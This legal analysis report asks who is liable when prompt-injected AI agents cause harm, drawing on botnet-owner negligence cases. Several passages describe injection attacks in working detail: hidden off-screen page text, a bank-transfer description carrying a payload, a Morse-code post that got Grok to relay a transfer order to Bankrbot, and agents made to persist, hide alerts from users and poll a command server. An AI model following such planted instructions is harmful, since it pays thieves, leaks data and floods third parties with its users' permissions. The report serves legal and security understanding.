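# Who is liable when a prompt-injected AI agent does damage? Lessons from botnet and compromised-computer law

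## What is a prompt-injected agent, and why compare it with a hijacked computer?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next. The attacker places text where the model will read it, worded so that the system treats it as an instruction. With a chatbot, the result is usually a strange answer. The risk is greater with an AI agent, because it carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions is an injected agent, and it can make payments, delete or leak data, or attack other systems with whatever permissions its user gave it.

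Whoever wrote the hidden text is liable for the resulting damage, but such people are hard to identify and seldom worth suing. The victim will look for someone easier to reach: the business that deployed the agent, the company that made it, the website that hosted the text, or the person whose accounts the agent used. Injected agents are new, but courts, regulators and prosecutors have dealt for more than twenty years with hijacked computers that strangers used to harm third parties. How far their answers apply to injected agents depends first on how similar the two are technically.

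### How hidden text becomes an instruction

An agent runs in a loop. A program gives the model one long text containing standing instructions from the business that runs the agent, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model continues the text and may call a tool, for instance to open a web page. The program opens the page, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Everything the agent reads along the way is added to the same text, including pages, emails and files written by strangers.

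Prompt injection resembles older attacks. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) traces many classic security flaws to the mixing of data with commands. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a box meant for a name or an address, and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why they cannot prevent prompt injection in the same way. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can mark out a slot whose contents the engine will never run. A language model has no such division. It receives a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and a sentence in a job applicant's CV arrives in the same form as the recruiter's instruction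 to assess it. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to approve the application, the model may respond as though the recruiter had written it.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its proper instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make an attack harder, but neither creates the missing boundary. David C therefore thinks developers may well never fully close the hole, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a privileged program that an unprivileged outsider gets to act on their behalf. At Google, Gavish (2026) similarly wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

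A test on a real bank shows how little an attacker may have to do. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that their security firm tried on the assistant in the app of Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and wrote the injection in the transfer's description field. The attack took effect only when the customer asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as a request to see recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, the description entered the model's input with them, and the customer got a personalized phishing message inside the bank's app. The attack needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

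Now suppose that a travel company offers its customers an agent that can browse the web and pay with their cards. The agent is built on another company's model. A customer asks it to plan a trip, and it opens a page of hotel reviews. One reviewer has hidden a passage off the edge of the screen, where human visitors won't see it, but the agent's software passes the whole page to the model. The passage is written like a routine notice about completing a booking, with instructions to pay a deposit into a particular account and repeatedly check availability at a particular small hotel. The agent pays $4,000 from the customer's card into the account, which belongs to a thief. It then sends the hotel's booking system so many requests that the system stops working, which costs the hotel $90,000 in lost bookings.

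The rest of this report uses this example and the following terms for the parties. The travel company, which puts the agent to work, is the deployer. The maker of the model is the vendor, the review website is the carrying site, and the customer, who gave the agent its task and card, is the user. The hotel is an outside victim. It has no contract with the deployer, the vendor or the user, and may never have heard of any of them.

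### The hijacked computer

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that follow an attacker's orders without their owners' knowledge. The attacker gets into each machine through a weakness, such as a known flaw the owner has not patched or a factory password nobody changed, and installs a small program called a bot. The bot periodically contacts a server the attacker controls to collect orders, an arrangement engineers call command and control. The bot owner, meaning the person or firm that owns the computer, keeps using the machine and may notice only a slow connection. Mirai, one of the best-known botnets, spread in 2016 through home routers and security cameras by trying a short list of default passwords.

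Attackers use botnets to send spam, to mine cryptocurrency and, most importantly for the law of liability, to mount denial-of-service attacks. A server can answer only so many requests at a time, so an attacker who sends more than that keeps real customers from getting a reply. When the requests come from thousands of bots, the attack is "distributed", and the target cannot end it by blocking one address.

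As with the travel agent, a stranger controls the hijacked computer, its owner does not know, and the damage falls on an outsider. The hotel is in much the same position as a business that a botnet has knocked offline. The two attacks also scale in a similar way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single poisoned page or document can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort by the attacker, much as one unpatched flaw exposes every machine that has it.

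But the resemblance is imperfect, and some of the differences affect who should pay. A bot gives the attacker a processor and an internet connection, but an attacker who wants the owner's money must still find a password or a card number. An agent already has its user's permissions. When the travel agent pays the thief, it uses the customer's real card through the ordinary channel, and nothing about the transaction looks like a break-in. David C therefore tells designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can use.

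Many owners of hijacked computers could have kept the attacker out by installing an update or changing a password, but a deployer has no update that would remove the weakness behind prompt injection, because injection exploits the way the model works. An accusation of carelessness therefore has to be about something else, most likely what the deployer allowed the agent to do and what checks were in place.

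A hijacked computer also has an owner, whereas an agent has several parties in roughly that role. The travel company runs the agent, the vendor supplies the model, and the customer set the task and provided the payment card. Anyone who argues that "the owner" should be liable for an injected agent must specify which of them they mean.

Injected agents are also less dependable than bots. Brodt and colleagues note that a malicious database command, an older kind of code injection, has the same effect each time, while the same injected text may work on one run and fail on the next. A victim who tries to reconstruct the event for a court may be unable to reproduce it. Many injections also end with the task, unless the attacker's text gets into the agent's long-term memory or a document the agent will consult later.

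### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have begun to try this on the public web, though most have put little effort into it so far. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers looked for typical injection phrases, had a model sort the hits by intent, and checked the remainder by hand. Much of what they found was harmless or self-serving, such as pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, and text promoting a business over its rivals. Some site owners had used injections to keep agents away. Malicious injections, which were attempts to steal data or wipe the user's machine, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

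News reports have widely repeated that figure, but it is a relative increase, and Google gave no count of malicious pages from which to judge the size of the problem. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses unusual ones, so the true number could be much higher. But Google's researchers judged the malicious attempts crude, often the work of individuals running experiments, and saw no sign that attackers had used the more advanced published techniques at scale. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared these results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint's researchers saw the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tooling.

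Other studies of the live web have reached compatible conclusions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari 2026), which studied how common injections are, found that this kind of interference is already present and is a growing source of tension between automated visitors and the sites they use. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also observed injections on working websites, and its article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples it quotes.

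Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the summer of 2026, is the most detailed record of attempts at theft. The security company's researchers found a website that posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software and had climbed the search results. The attacker had placed text off-screen, and repeated it in the machine-readable data that search engines use, telling visiting agents that they could clear an error by buying a $3 developer license, payable by card or in cryptocurrency. The researchers traced related sites through ten repositories that the same attacker kept on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. A separate campaign used hidden text to pass off a counterfeit of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, as the genuine site.

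To see whether the payment trick worked, Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it against the fake documentation with 26 different models. Four of them paid. The company called this "measurable real-world impact", but that overstates the result, because the test took place in a sandbox with no real money and the report identifies no actual user whose agent had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the sums the site demanded, and the researchers suspect that they came from earlier schemes. The test does show that a real criminal's live trap would have worked on some of the models that deployers could choose. Criminals evidently expect to profit from such attacks, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 they were developing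 tools for the purpose.

On May 4, 2026, someone took 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The wallet had been assigned to Grok's account by Bankrbot, a second AI system that transfers cryptocurrency on commands written in ordinary language. It held a membership token that reportedly widened its power to make transfers. The thief posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it and published the result, which told Bankrbot to send the coins, and Bankrbot sent them. The fullest account of the theft is CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026).

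CryptoSlate put the loss at $155,000 to $200,000, based on prices at the time. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives about $200,000, but relies on two press reports, one of which has $150,000 in its headline. The database also reports that the thief sent the membership token to the wallet beforehand, while CryptoSlate reports that the thief found it already there. Bankrbot's developer said that 80% of the money came back.

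The theft differs from the travel example in that the wallet was Grok's own rather than a customer's, and the injection was a public post rather than hidden text on a page that an agent happened to visit. According to the developer, an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored replies from Grok to prevent one model from passing an injection to another, but a rewrite of the software left that block out. A defendant who once had the safeguard will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

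### Agents run as a botnet

An attacker who can inject one agent would naturally try to keep control of it and add more. Researchers call injected text that behaves like malware in this way "promptware". Brodt and colleagues divide such an attack into seven stages, from entry through persistence and remote control to the final harm, and apply the scheme to thirty-six published studies and real incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They give two different counts of those that passed through four or more stages, at least twenty-one in the abstract and at least fifteen in the introduction. Their table lists only two of the thirty-six as achieving remote control through prompts alone. The earlier of these, from October 2024, planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new instructions from a page on GitHub.

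In March 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger went further with Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, a command server for hijacked agents. He took over three kinds of personal agent, one through a document, one through an email that nobody had to open, and one through a website. On OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, the injection wrote itself into a list of routine tasks that the agent runs every thirty minutes by default, and suppressed the messages that would have alerted the user. The agent then kept checking the server for new instructions. Rehberger wrote these in plain English, and the agent worked out the steps. For example, he could tell it to open the user's inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

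This closely resembles a classical botnet, including the regular check-ins, and Embrace The Red uses the word "botnet." Control over the agents was less reliable, though. Some carried out only part of their orders, one stopped following them after a while, and another identified the planted instructions while summarizing its notes for the day. All were Rehberger's own test agents, and he has not released the tool.

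His method still requires the attacker to get a document, an email or a link in front of each agent. Spira, Cohen and colleagues removed that step in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), using a technique they call HalluSquatting. When a user asks a coding agent to download a project by name, the model must supply the rest of the address, including the name of the account that owns the project. The researchers found that models often make up this name for recent projects, and that different models tend to make up the same one. An attacker can therefore query the models in advance, register the wrong address they are most likely to produce, and wait for agents to visit it.

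Spira and colleagues tried the attack on widely used products, with twenty runs for most of the coding assistants and ten for the personal assistants. In one set, Cursor, a coding assistant, fetched the planted project in seven of twenty runs and carried out the injected instructions in five of those seven, a rate of 25% overall. The rate ranged from 20% to 65% for the coding assistants and from 40% to 100% for the personal assistants, which included OpenClaw. The exact percentages are imprecise with so few runs, but even the lowest would be enough for an attacker who has chosen a project that thousands of people download. The botnet in the paper's title is hypothetical. Spira and colleagues showed that they could run commands on the user's machine, and they argue that a criminal could use the same opening to install a bot.

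These two situations differ legally. In HalluSquatting, the attacker uses the agent only to get in and ends up with an ordinary hijacked computer, so whatever rules govern bot owners apply to its owner almost unchanged. In Rehberger's demonstration, as in the travel example, the agent itself is the bot and no machine contains conventional malware, so those rules apply only by analogy, if at all.

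### What a victim would have to prove

The hotel's natural claim against anyone but the thief is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care that was owed to the victim. To succeed, a claimant must establish all four elements of negligence. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Second, the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. Third, the breach caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to recognize. Fourth, the claimant suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates.

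The hotel can easily show that it lost $90,000, but the travel company can contest everything else. The company will say that it owed no duty of care to a business it had never dealt with, and that the economic loss rule bars the claim anyway. Under that rule, negligence law usually does not compensate financial loss without injury or property damage. The company will also say that it took as much care as anyone could against a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. Finally, it will argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that ends the earlier careless party's liability. That argument depends largely on whether the crime was foreseeable, and the reports and demonstrations of 2026 weaken it, because a business that deploys an agent after their publication has had ample warning. Owners of hijacked computers could raise nearly all the same defenses when sued by the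 targets of a denial-of-service attack, years before anyone had built an agent.

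## Have owners of botnet computers been made to pay for the damage?

The best-known attempt to hold the owners of hijacked computers responsible for an attack ended before trial in 2001. The victim got a judge to take three servers offline for repair, but no court decided whether anyone owed it money. Lawyers at the time expected many more such claims. Almost twenty years later, *More Is Different* (Heverly, 2020) reviewed the law for victims of denial-of-service attacks who want to sue the owners, and judged that predicting the result was "uncertain at best and a complete guess at worst". Some of the obstacles would be just as serious for the hotel in the travel example, but others nearly disappear when an agent that a business chose to run did the damage.

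### Claims that never reached judgment

Interest in suing owners began with the attacks of February 2000, which knocked Yahoo, eBay, Amazon, CNN and other large sites offline for hours. The attacker was a fifteen-year-old in a Montreal suburb who went by Mafiaboy. *Suing the Insecure* (Henderson and Yarbrough 2002) says he had no special skill and preferred to hijack university computers, which were often insecure and had plenty of idle capacity. It cites estimates of the loss as high as $1.7 billion, but such figures were very loose, and Heverly gives one of just over $2 million. Mafiaboy was sentenced to eight months in juvenile detention and a $250 donation to charity. A victim who wanted compensation would have had to seek it from the universities.

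*Dealing with Liability Risks to Owners of Computers* (Bourque and Bell, 2000) found no reported case against the owner of a hijacked computer as of July 2000, but it described a dispute that seemed to be heading for the Scottish courts. In June, protesters had hijacked the web address nike.com and redirected it to a site hosted by FirstNET, and the extra traffic slowed the sites of FirstNET's other customers. FirstNET billed Nike for its help in dealing with the hijacking. When Nike refused to pay, FirstNET threatened to sue it for letting itself be hacked. Nike replied that it had asked for stronger protection of the address before the hijacking. Even a judgment would have been an imperfect guide to whether owners of botnet computers are liable, because the protesters had hijacked an address and not a computer. *Hackers' dupes could face legal threat* (Garside, 2001) reported that by February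 2001, twice as many clients were asking a London law firm about action against the sources of denial-of-service attacks as six months earlier.

The Texas case began that same month, on February 1, 2001, when an attack hit C.I. Host, a web-hosting company in Fort Worth with 90,000 customers. TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible* reproduces a press account of the case. C.I. Host sued the companies whose web servers had taken part in a Texas district court, alleging that they had either attacked it themselves or allowed someone else to. The companies, which the account does not name, answered that they were a hacker's victims too. A judge issued a temporary restraining order that shut down three of the servers until the companies could prove that they had fixed the vulnerabilities. The case moved to a federal court and never went to trial.

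A judge grants a temporary restraining order quickly and on limited evidence, to prevent further harm until there can be a proper hearing. The judge does not decide whether the defendant was negligent or owes damages, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts. C.I. Host's suit therefore left every element of negligence open, but it shows that a judge was willing to take hijacked machines off the network at a victim's request before anyone had settled who was to blame.

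The hotel might want the same remedy while the agent was still flooding its booking system. The server companies could meet the judge's condition by installing a fix and proving it, but the travel company has no fix for prompt injection. The same order would therefore keep its agent offline permanently, unless the judge accepted something less, such as a cap on the number of requests the agent can send.

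TaoSecurity also mentions that Exigent International, a US government contractor, sued a Swedish firm and the University of Kaiserslautern in Germany. A hacker had stolen the source code of Exigent's satellite software, apparently through a computer at the university, and passed it on through a web service that the Swedish firm owned. The suit concerned stolen code rather than a flood of traffic, and TaoSecurity reports only that Exigent filed it.

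In August 2001, the Stanford law professor Margaret Jane Radin knew of no reported decision on a company's liability for a hacker's attack (Kaplan, 2001, *Can Hacking Victims Be Held Legally Liable?*). That December, Kenneally wrote in *Stepping on the Digital Scale* (2001) that no court had squarely addressed liability for failing to secure a computer. A federal court in New York upheld damages for a denial-of-service attack in *Massre v. Bibiyan* (2014), but the defendant was the attacker. Owners' liability was still a novel question when Heverly wrote about it in 2020, and courts would have to approach it by analogy. Bick (2015) therefore overstated the law in *The Internet User's Duty of Care* by telling lawyers that every internet user now owes every other user a duty to keep systems secure.

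### Duty to a stranger

An owner's first defense is that they owed no duty of care to the victim, who was a stranger. Heverly tests this defense against the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law. Courts often follow the Restatement but are free to reject it, as several have on this point. Under the Restatement, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. They have no duty to protect others from a danger they did not create unless a statute imposes one, they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or another exception applies.

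Connecting an insecure computer to the internet could count as an act that created a risk, or it could count only as a failure to guard others against criminals. In the second case, the victim needs an exception, and Heverly finds none that clearly fits.

Henderson and Yarbrough thought the owner's duty of care was obvious. They imagined a car with a defect that makes a tire burst without warning within an hour of being kicked. If such kicks were common and widely reported, an owner who knew of the defect and kept driving would be negligent toward anyone the car hit. They also relied on a draft of the Restatement under which findings of no duty would be unusual, but the final version dropped the language they used. Heverly also objects to the car analogy, because the car's owner is driving when the tire bursts, whereas the owner of a hijacked computer can use it for years without hurting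 anyone until the attacker sends an order. This seems right, but it shows only that the computer owner's part in the harm is smaller than the driver's.

Other courts weigh a list of factors when deciding whether to recognize a new duty. New Jersey's are the relationship between the parties, the nature of the risk, the defendant's opportunity and ability to take care, and the public interest. In *Kubert v. Best* (2013), a New Jersey appeals court applied these factors and held that a person who texts a driver can be liable to someone the driver then hits, but only if the sender knew, or had special reason to know, that the driver would read the message while driving. Most bot owners have no comparable knowledge, because they don't know that an attacker is using their machine. In Heverly's analysis, the lack of any relationship between the parties also weighs against a duty, while the remaining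 factors depend on who the owner is. A company with rooms full of servers can do much more harm than a family with one laptop, and unlike the family, it has staff who can prevent it.

Another question is how far a duty can reach. Bourque and Bell expected the parties to repeat the arguments of *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case in which a passenger's package of fireworks exploded and toppled scales onto a woman some distance away. The majority held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her, while the dissent would have recognized a duty to the world at large. A hijacked computer can attack any site on earth. Chandler argues in *Liability for Botnet Attacks* (2006), which deals mainly with Canadian law, that this is a reason to widen the duty. Leaving a key in a car won't hurt anyone on the other side of the world, but leaving a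 network insecure might, and Chandler thinks people who depend on each other this much should have to look out for each other. Radin drew nearly the opposite lesson, according to Heverly, because courts hesitate to expose a defendant to a large and unknown risk that is out of proportion to its role.

The hotel has a better argument that it was owed a duty than most botnet victims would. The requests came from a program the travel company was itself running, not from an idle machine that somebody else had taken over, and the company knew that the agent's job included reading text written by strangers. Under *Palsgraf*, it helps that hotels are among the first outsiders anyone would expect a travel agent program to harm, since it deals with their booking systems every day. But the Restatement's ordinary duty concerns physical harm, and the hotel lost bookings.

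### Leaving the key in the ignition

Even an owner who owes a duty can argue that the criminal is to blame. Courts have considered this argument many times outside computing, in cases that the law professor Robert Rabin grouped as "enabling torts", where the defendant carelessly gave a wrongdoer the means to hurt someone. In the standard example, a car owner leaves the key in the ignition, a thief takes the car and runs somebody down, and the injured person sues the owner. American courts have split on whether the owner is liable.

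In California, whether a vehicle's owner is liable for damage done by someone who takes it without permission depends on "special circumstances". Heverly reproduces a list of the state's decisions that an appeals court compiled in *Hosking v. San Pedro Marine* (1979). Courts had found special circumstances where the defendant left a 26-ton bulldozer unlocked and unattended, and where a partly loaded two-ton truck was to stand for a long time in a neighborhood with little respect for the law. They had also found them where a dealer commonly left keys in the cars on the lot, and where a parking attendant did the same despite earlier thefts. They had not found them where the key was left in an ordinary car in an unattended lot, or where the operator of a farm camp always left the keys in its trucks. The farm camp decision is hard to reconcile with the one against the dealer, but broadly, the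 owner's risk of liability rises with how dangerous the vehicle is in the wrong hands and how much warning the owner had about thieves.

Owners have won under the doctrine of superseding cause, which older courts applied strictly when the later act was deliberate. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked through the defendant's fault and a man threw a match on it. The court held that the defendant remained liable if the man was merely careless, but not if he meant to start a fire. Under that approach every bot owner would escape liability, because denial-of-service attacks are deliberate.

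Modern courts are more willing to ask whether the crime was foreseeable. If the defendant's conduct was careless because a crime was likely, it makes little sense to let the crime excuse it. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third), which follows this reasoning, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. A comment adds that the defendant may have made available the instrument that the wrongdoer used, which could describe a hijacked computer. But the comment's examples involve people who knowingly hand something over, such as the lender of a car, so Heverly doubts that the section would decide a botnet case. Chandler is more confident because Canadian courts have held landlords liable for attacks on tenants in badly secured buildings. They have also held people in charge of vehicles liable for leaving the keys behind, where a theft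 and an injury were reasonably foreseeable.

The misuse of insecure computers was generally foreseeable, at least after February 2000. Kenneally points to the security bulletins, where readers could learn about holes and remedies. It is harder to say whether a court would attribute that general knowledge to a computer's owner. Lilian Edwards, whose work Heverly discusses, saw difficulties in saying that home users could foresee harm to a distant website. Heverly adds that the parked car is a poor comparison. For it to be accurate, the attacker would have to hide under the car and throw rocks at distant people while it idled in the owner's garage, leaving no trace and never affecting how the car drove.

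The travel company is more like the parking lot with earlier thefts, because it has had the published warnings of 2026. If the agent can make payments and send requests without limit, the bulldozer is also a fair comparison.

The order of events also differs from that in the ignition cases, which may help the hotel. A car thief acts after the owner has walked away. Here, the attacker had finished writing the hotel review before the customer asked for a trip, and the travel company's software then fetched the page, passed the text to the model and sent the flood of requests. This matters because a superseding cause is by definition a later act. The company would reply that the relevant decision was to release the agent, which probably came before the review, and that the injection took effect only afterwards. A court could accept that, but the company, unlike a motorist who has left the car,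 would then have to explain why its continued operation of the agent should not count as its own conduct.

### Lost bookings and the economic loss rule

The economic loss rule is probably the hotel's most serious obstacle, and it remains when an agent takes the place of a botnet. A person hit by a stolen car can recover lost wages along with the medical bills, but a business that loses sales because its website is down may have suffered only what courts call pure economic loss.

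Chandler lists the usual reasons for limiting negligence claims for purely financial loss. Financial harm spreads easily from one business to another, so a moment's carelessness might create liability without any predictable limit, and the claims could overwhelm the courts. Parties to a contract have often decided who bears a loss, and tort law should not override their agreement. A free market also depends on people being able to cause each other financial loss, as a shop does when it takes a rival's customers. The law also regards money as less deserving of protection than bodies and property.

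Commentators disagree on whether a denial-of-service attack falls under the rule on pure economic loss. Henderson and Yarbrough treat an inability to serve customers as physical harm, and compare it to blocking the entrance of a shop. Heverly reaches a similar result through *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), which involved a company whose software repeatedly searched eBay's site. A federal court in California allowed a claim for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property, because eBay's servers could not have carried the load if others had done the same. Intel later lost a similar claim over unwanted emails in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) because the messages had not impaired its computers. A denial-of-service attack that stops a server would easily count as impairment. Chandler, by contrast, expects most victims to be left with pure economic loss, since these attacks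 interrupt service but seldom destroy data.

Chandler's view looks like the safer prediction. Trespass to chattels is a claim against someone who interferes with property on purpose, and eBay was asking the court to stop a known company from continuing to interfere. The judge in that setting regarded an overloaded server as injured property, but another judge may not do so in a negligence case over three days of lost sales. Heverly's inference from such cases is reasonable, but they do not establish it.

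A victim may also argue for an exception to the rule. In *Union Oil v. Oppen*, commercial fishermen recovered lost profits from oil companies after a large spill. No private owner could sue for damage to the sea itself, and the oil companies were best placed to prevent that damage. Chandler proposes treating the internet as a similar public resource. New Jersey's highest court relaxed the rule in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), though Heverly regards such departures as limited. The American Law Institute published a Restatement on liability for economic harm in 2020. The 2012 draft, which Butler discusses in *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* (2017), stated the rule more narrowly than the strictest courts do. Under the draft, there is no general duty to avoid causing economic loss by accident, but courts may recognize duties in particular situations.

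On the facts so far, the hotel's $90,000 is pure economic loss. Its lawyers should find out whether the flood did more than stop the system, because corrupted reservation records or a damaged server would give the hotel property damage to support a claim for the rest. Some servers crashed in the February 2000 attacks, and the crashes occasionally damaged hardware or software. Without property damage, the hotel can argue that the main concern behind the economic loss rule, liability to an unlimited number of people, is weak where one agent has harmed one hotel. It also had no contract with the travel company that a tort claim could disrupt. These are good arguments in a state that is open to exceptions, but in a state that applies the rule strictly, the claim would fail however careless the company had been.

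### One machine among thousands

A botnet victim who overcomes all of this and finds one of the owners must still show that the harm would not have happened without that owner's carelessness. This is hard to show for a large botnet, because removing one computer would almost never prevent the harm. An attack in September 2016 used more than 145,000 devices, and the ZeroAccess botnet had about 1.9 million computers.

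Courts relax the usual test of causation when several causes merge. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire the railway had carelessly started joined another fire and destroyed a house. The railway argued that the other fire would have burned the house down anyway, but the court held the railway liable because its fire had been a substantial factor in the loss. One webcam contributes far less to a botnet attack than the railway's fire did to that loss, and Heverly concludes that owners of small systems should usually escape liability on this ground. A court could roughly estimate an owner's contribution by comparing the power of their machines and the speed of their connection with the attack as a whole. A small business's fifteen hijacked computers would be a trivial part of an attack on Google but might be a substantial part of an attack on another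 small business.

Henderson and Yarbrough foresaw a related defense, that the attacker would have used someone else's machine anyway. This was plausible, since Chandler reports that criminals could get hijacked computers for 5 to 10 cents each. Henderson and Yarbrough reply that an owner should not escape liability just because many others are equally careless, and they cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) for the principle that a whole industry's standards may be too low. But that case is about how much care the law requires, not whether one owner's carelessness made any difference to the victim.

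If the victim does establish causation, a single owner may have to pay for the whole loss. Many states apply joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the entire loss from any one of those responsible, who must then pursue the others for their shares. If the botnet of September 2016 had caused the hotel's $90,000 loss, and each of its 145,000 devices had contributed equally, a fair share would be about 62 cents per device. Under joint and several liability, the one owner whom the hotel managed to identify could owe all $90,000, with no realistic hope of recovering the rest from the other owners. Heverly does not see market-share liability as a solution either. California's highest court used it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) to divide damages among the makers of a drug when patients could not tell whose pills they had taken. Those companies sold the same product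 in the same market, whereas bot owners have in common only that an attacker found them.

The hotel does not have to divide the harm among thousands of machines, because one injected agent sent all the requests and the booking system would have kept working without them. The travel company therefore cannot argue that its contribution was too small to matter or that someone else's agent would have done the same damage. The hotel must still prove that reasonable care would have prevented the flood of requests.

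This advantage depends on the attack involving few agents. A review page can inject every agent that reads it, and if agents from twenty travel companies had each sent a twentieth of the requests, the hotel would again have to argue that each company's share was a substantial factor in the harm. Twenty businesses with records of what their agents did would still be much easier to pursue than the owners of the computers in a botnet.

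### Who is worth suing, and who ought to pay

Most owners of hijacked computers make poor defendants even when the law is against them. They are scattered across many countries and hard to identify, and a typical household could not pay for a large company's lost sales. The companies that could pay have lawyers, who would raise every defense described above. Customers have had more success in bringing claims to court over data breaches, but they sue a company they have dealt with and can name. The hotel is in a similar position once it traces the requests, because the travel company is a business with an address, revenue and possibly insurance.

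A defendant with money will also examine the victim's conduct. Bourque and Bell found a precedent in *Computer Tool & Engineering v. Northern States Power*, where a company sued over a power surge that had damaged its equipment. The jury cut the award substantially because the company knew about surges and had not bought an inexpensive protective device. Protection against denial-of-service attacks was more expensive. Large American internet providers charged about $12,000 a month for it when Chandler wrote, and few courts would have blamed a small business for going without it. The travel company could still ask why the hotel's system kept accepting availability checks from one source, since a flood from a single agent is far easier to block than one from a botnet.

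The scholars who wanted owners to pay were mainly concerned with incentives. An owner loses little when a bot sends out attack traffic, because malware writers avoid disturbing owners, who might then remove the bot. Money spent on keeping bots out mostly protects other people. Kenneally argues that without liability the cheapest course is to take the least care, and that each party on the network should answer for the part it can control. Henderson and Yarbrough add that victims can recover damages only from someone able to pay, and that many hijacked machines belong to institutions with assets.

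Several writers accept the point about incentives but would make someone other than the computer's owner pay. Chandler considers lawsuits against individual users inefficient because they are expensive, many of the users live abroad, and even careful people get infected. Chandler sees internet providers, who can spot attack traffic and disconnect infected machines, and makers of insecure software as better targets. In a newspaper article summarized by Bourque and Bell, the economist Hal Varian argued for charging the operators of the networks that contain the hijacked machines, such as universities, because the average user is "essentially clueless" about preventing a takeover. Radin was also concerned mainly with other defendants. According to Kaplan's report of that work, the companies at significant risk were the attacked websites, whose own customers might sue, and the network companies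 that carried the traffic.

Heverly makes the fullest case against general liability for owners. If a family could owe Amazon damages for an attack it knew nothing about, people might take their devices off the internet. Small users also have sensible reasons to delay updates, which sometimes break other programs, and updates don't protect against undiscovered flaws. Victims who can't recover all their losses also have a reason to keep improving their defenses. Heverly therefore proposes dividing owners mainly by how much computing and network power the attacker took from them, with some weight for commercial purpose and technical skill. Owners whose machines supplied a lot of power would owe a duty of care, while those whose machines supplied little would owe one only in the rare case where their machines played a significant part in the attack, which can happen when the target is also small.

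By these measures the travel company should owe the hotel a duty. It does business online, it has technical staff or can hire them, and its agent supplied all the power in the attack. Its customer only typed a request and had no say in how many messages the agent would send. People who run a personal agent on their own computer are harder to classify. Heverly's leniency toward home users rests on the assumption that one home machine can do little damage by itself. That was fair for a webcam in a botnet of 145,000, but not for a single injected agent that can make payments and stop a small hotel's bookings, even if its owner is no more expert than the webcam's.

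## How do hacking law and botnet takedowns treat the owner of a hijacked machine?

Criminal law treats the owner of a hijacked computer more leniently than a negligence suit might. Hacking offenses generally require intent, and an owner who knows nothing of an attack cannot intend it. In botnet cases, the US government has repaired owners' machines and announced no penalty for any owner. Owners could still owe compensation, since people can be negligent without intending harm. Hacking law must also deal with the stranger who writes the hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, although Congress did not have such agents in mind when it passed the main hacking statute. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on who is using a website when an agent visits it, a question that affects everyone involved.

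### Blaming the malware

In September 2001, a denial-of-service attack severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems. It came from the home computer of Aaron Caffrey, a teenager in Dorset, England, whose case was the first a British jury decided under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Caffrey admitted belonging to the hacker group Allied Haxor Elite, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and agreed that his machine had launched the attack. Prosecutors argued that he had aimed at another chat-room user and hit the port by mistake. Caffrey said someone else had taken over his computer with a Trojan, a malicious program that poses as a harmless one, and had planted the evidence against him.

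Forensic examiners found attack tools on Caffrey's computer but no trace of a Trojan. The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reports that the case therefore depended on whether a Trojan could have erased itself, which the prosecution's experts denied. The jury unanimously acquitted him after three hours. Earlier that year, British prosecutors had accepted expert evidence that a Trojan could have put 14 illegal images on the computer of another man, who was also cleared.

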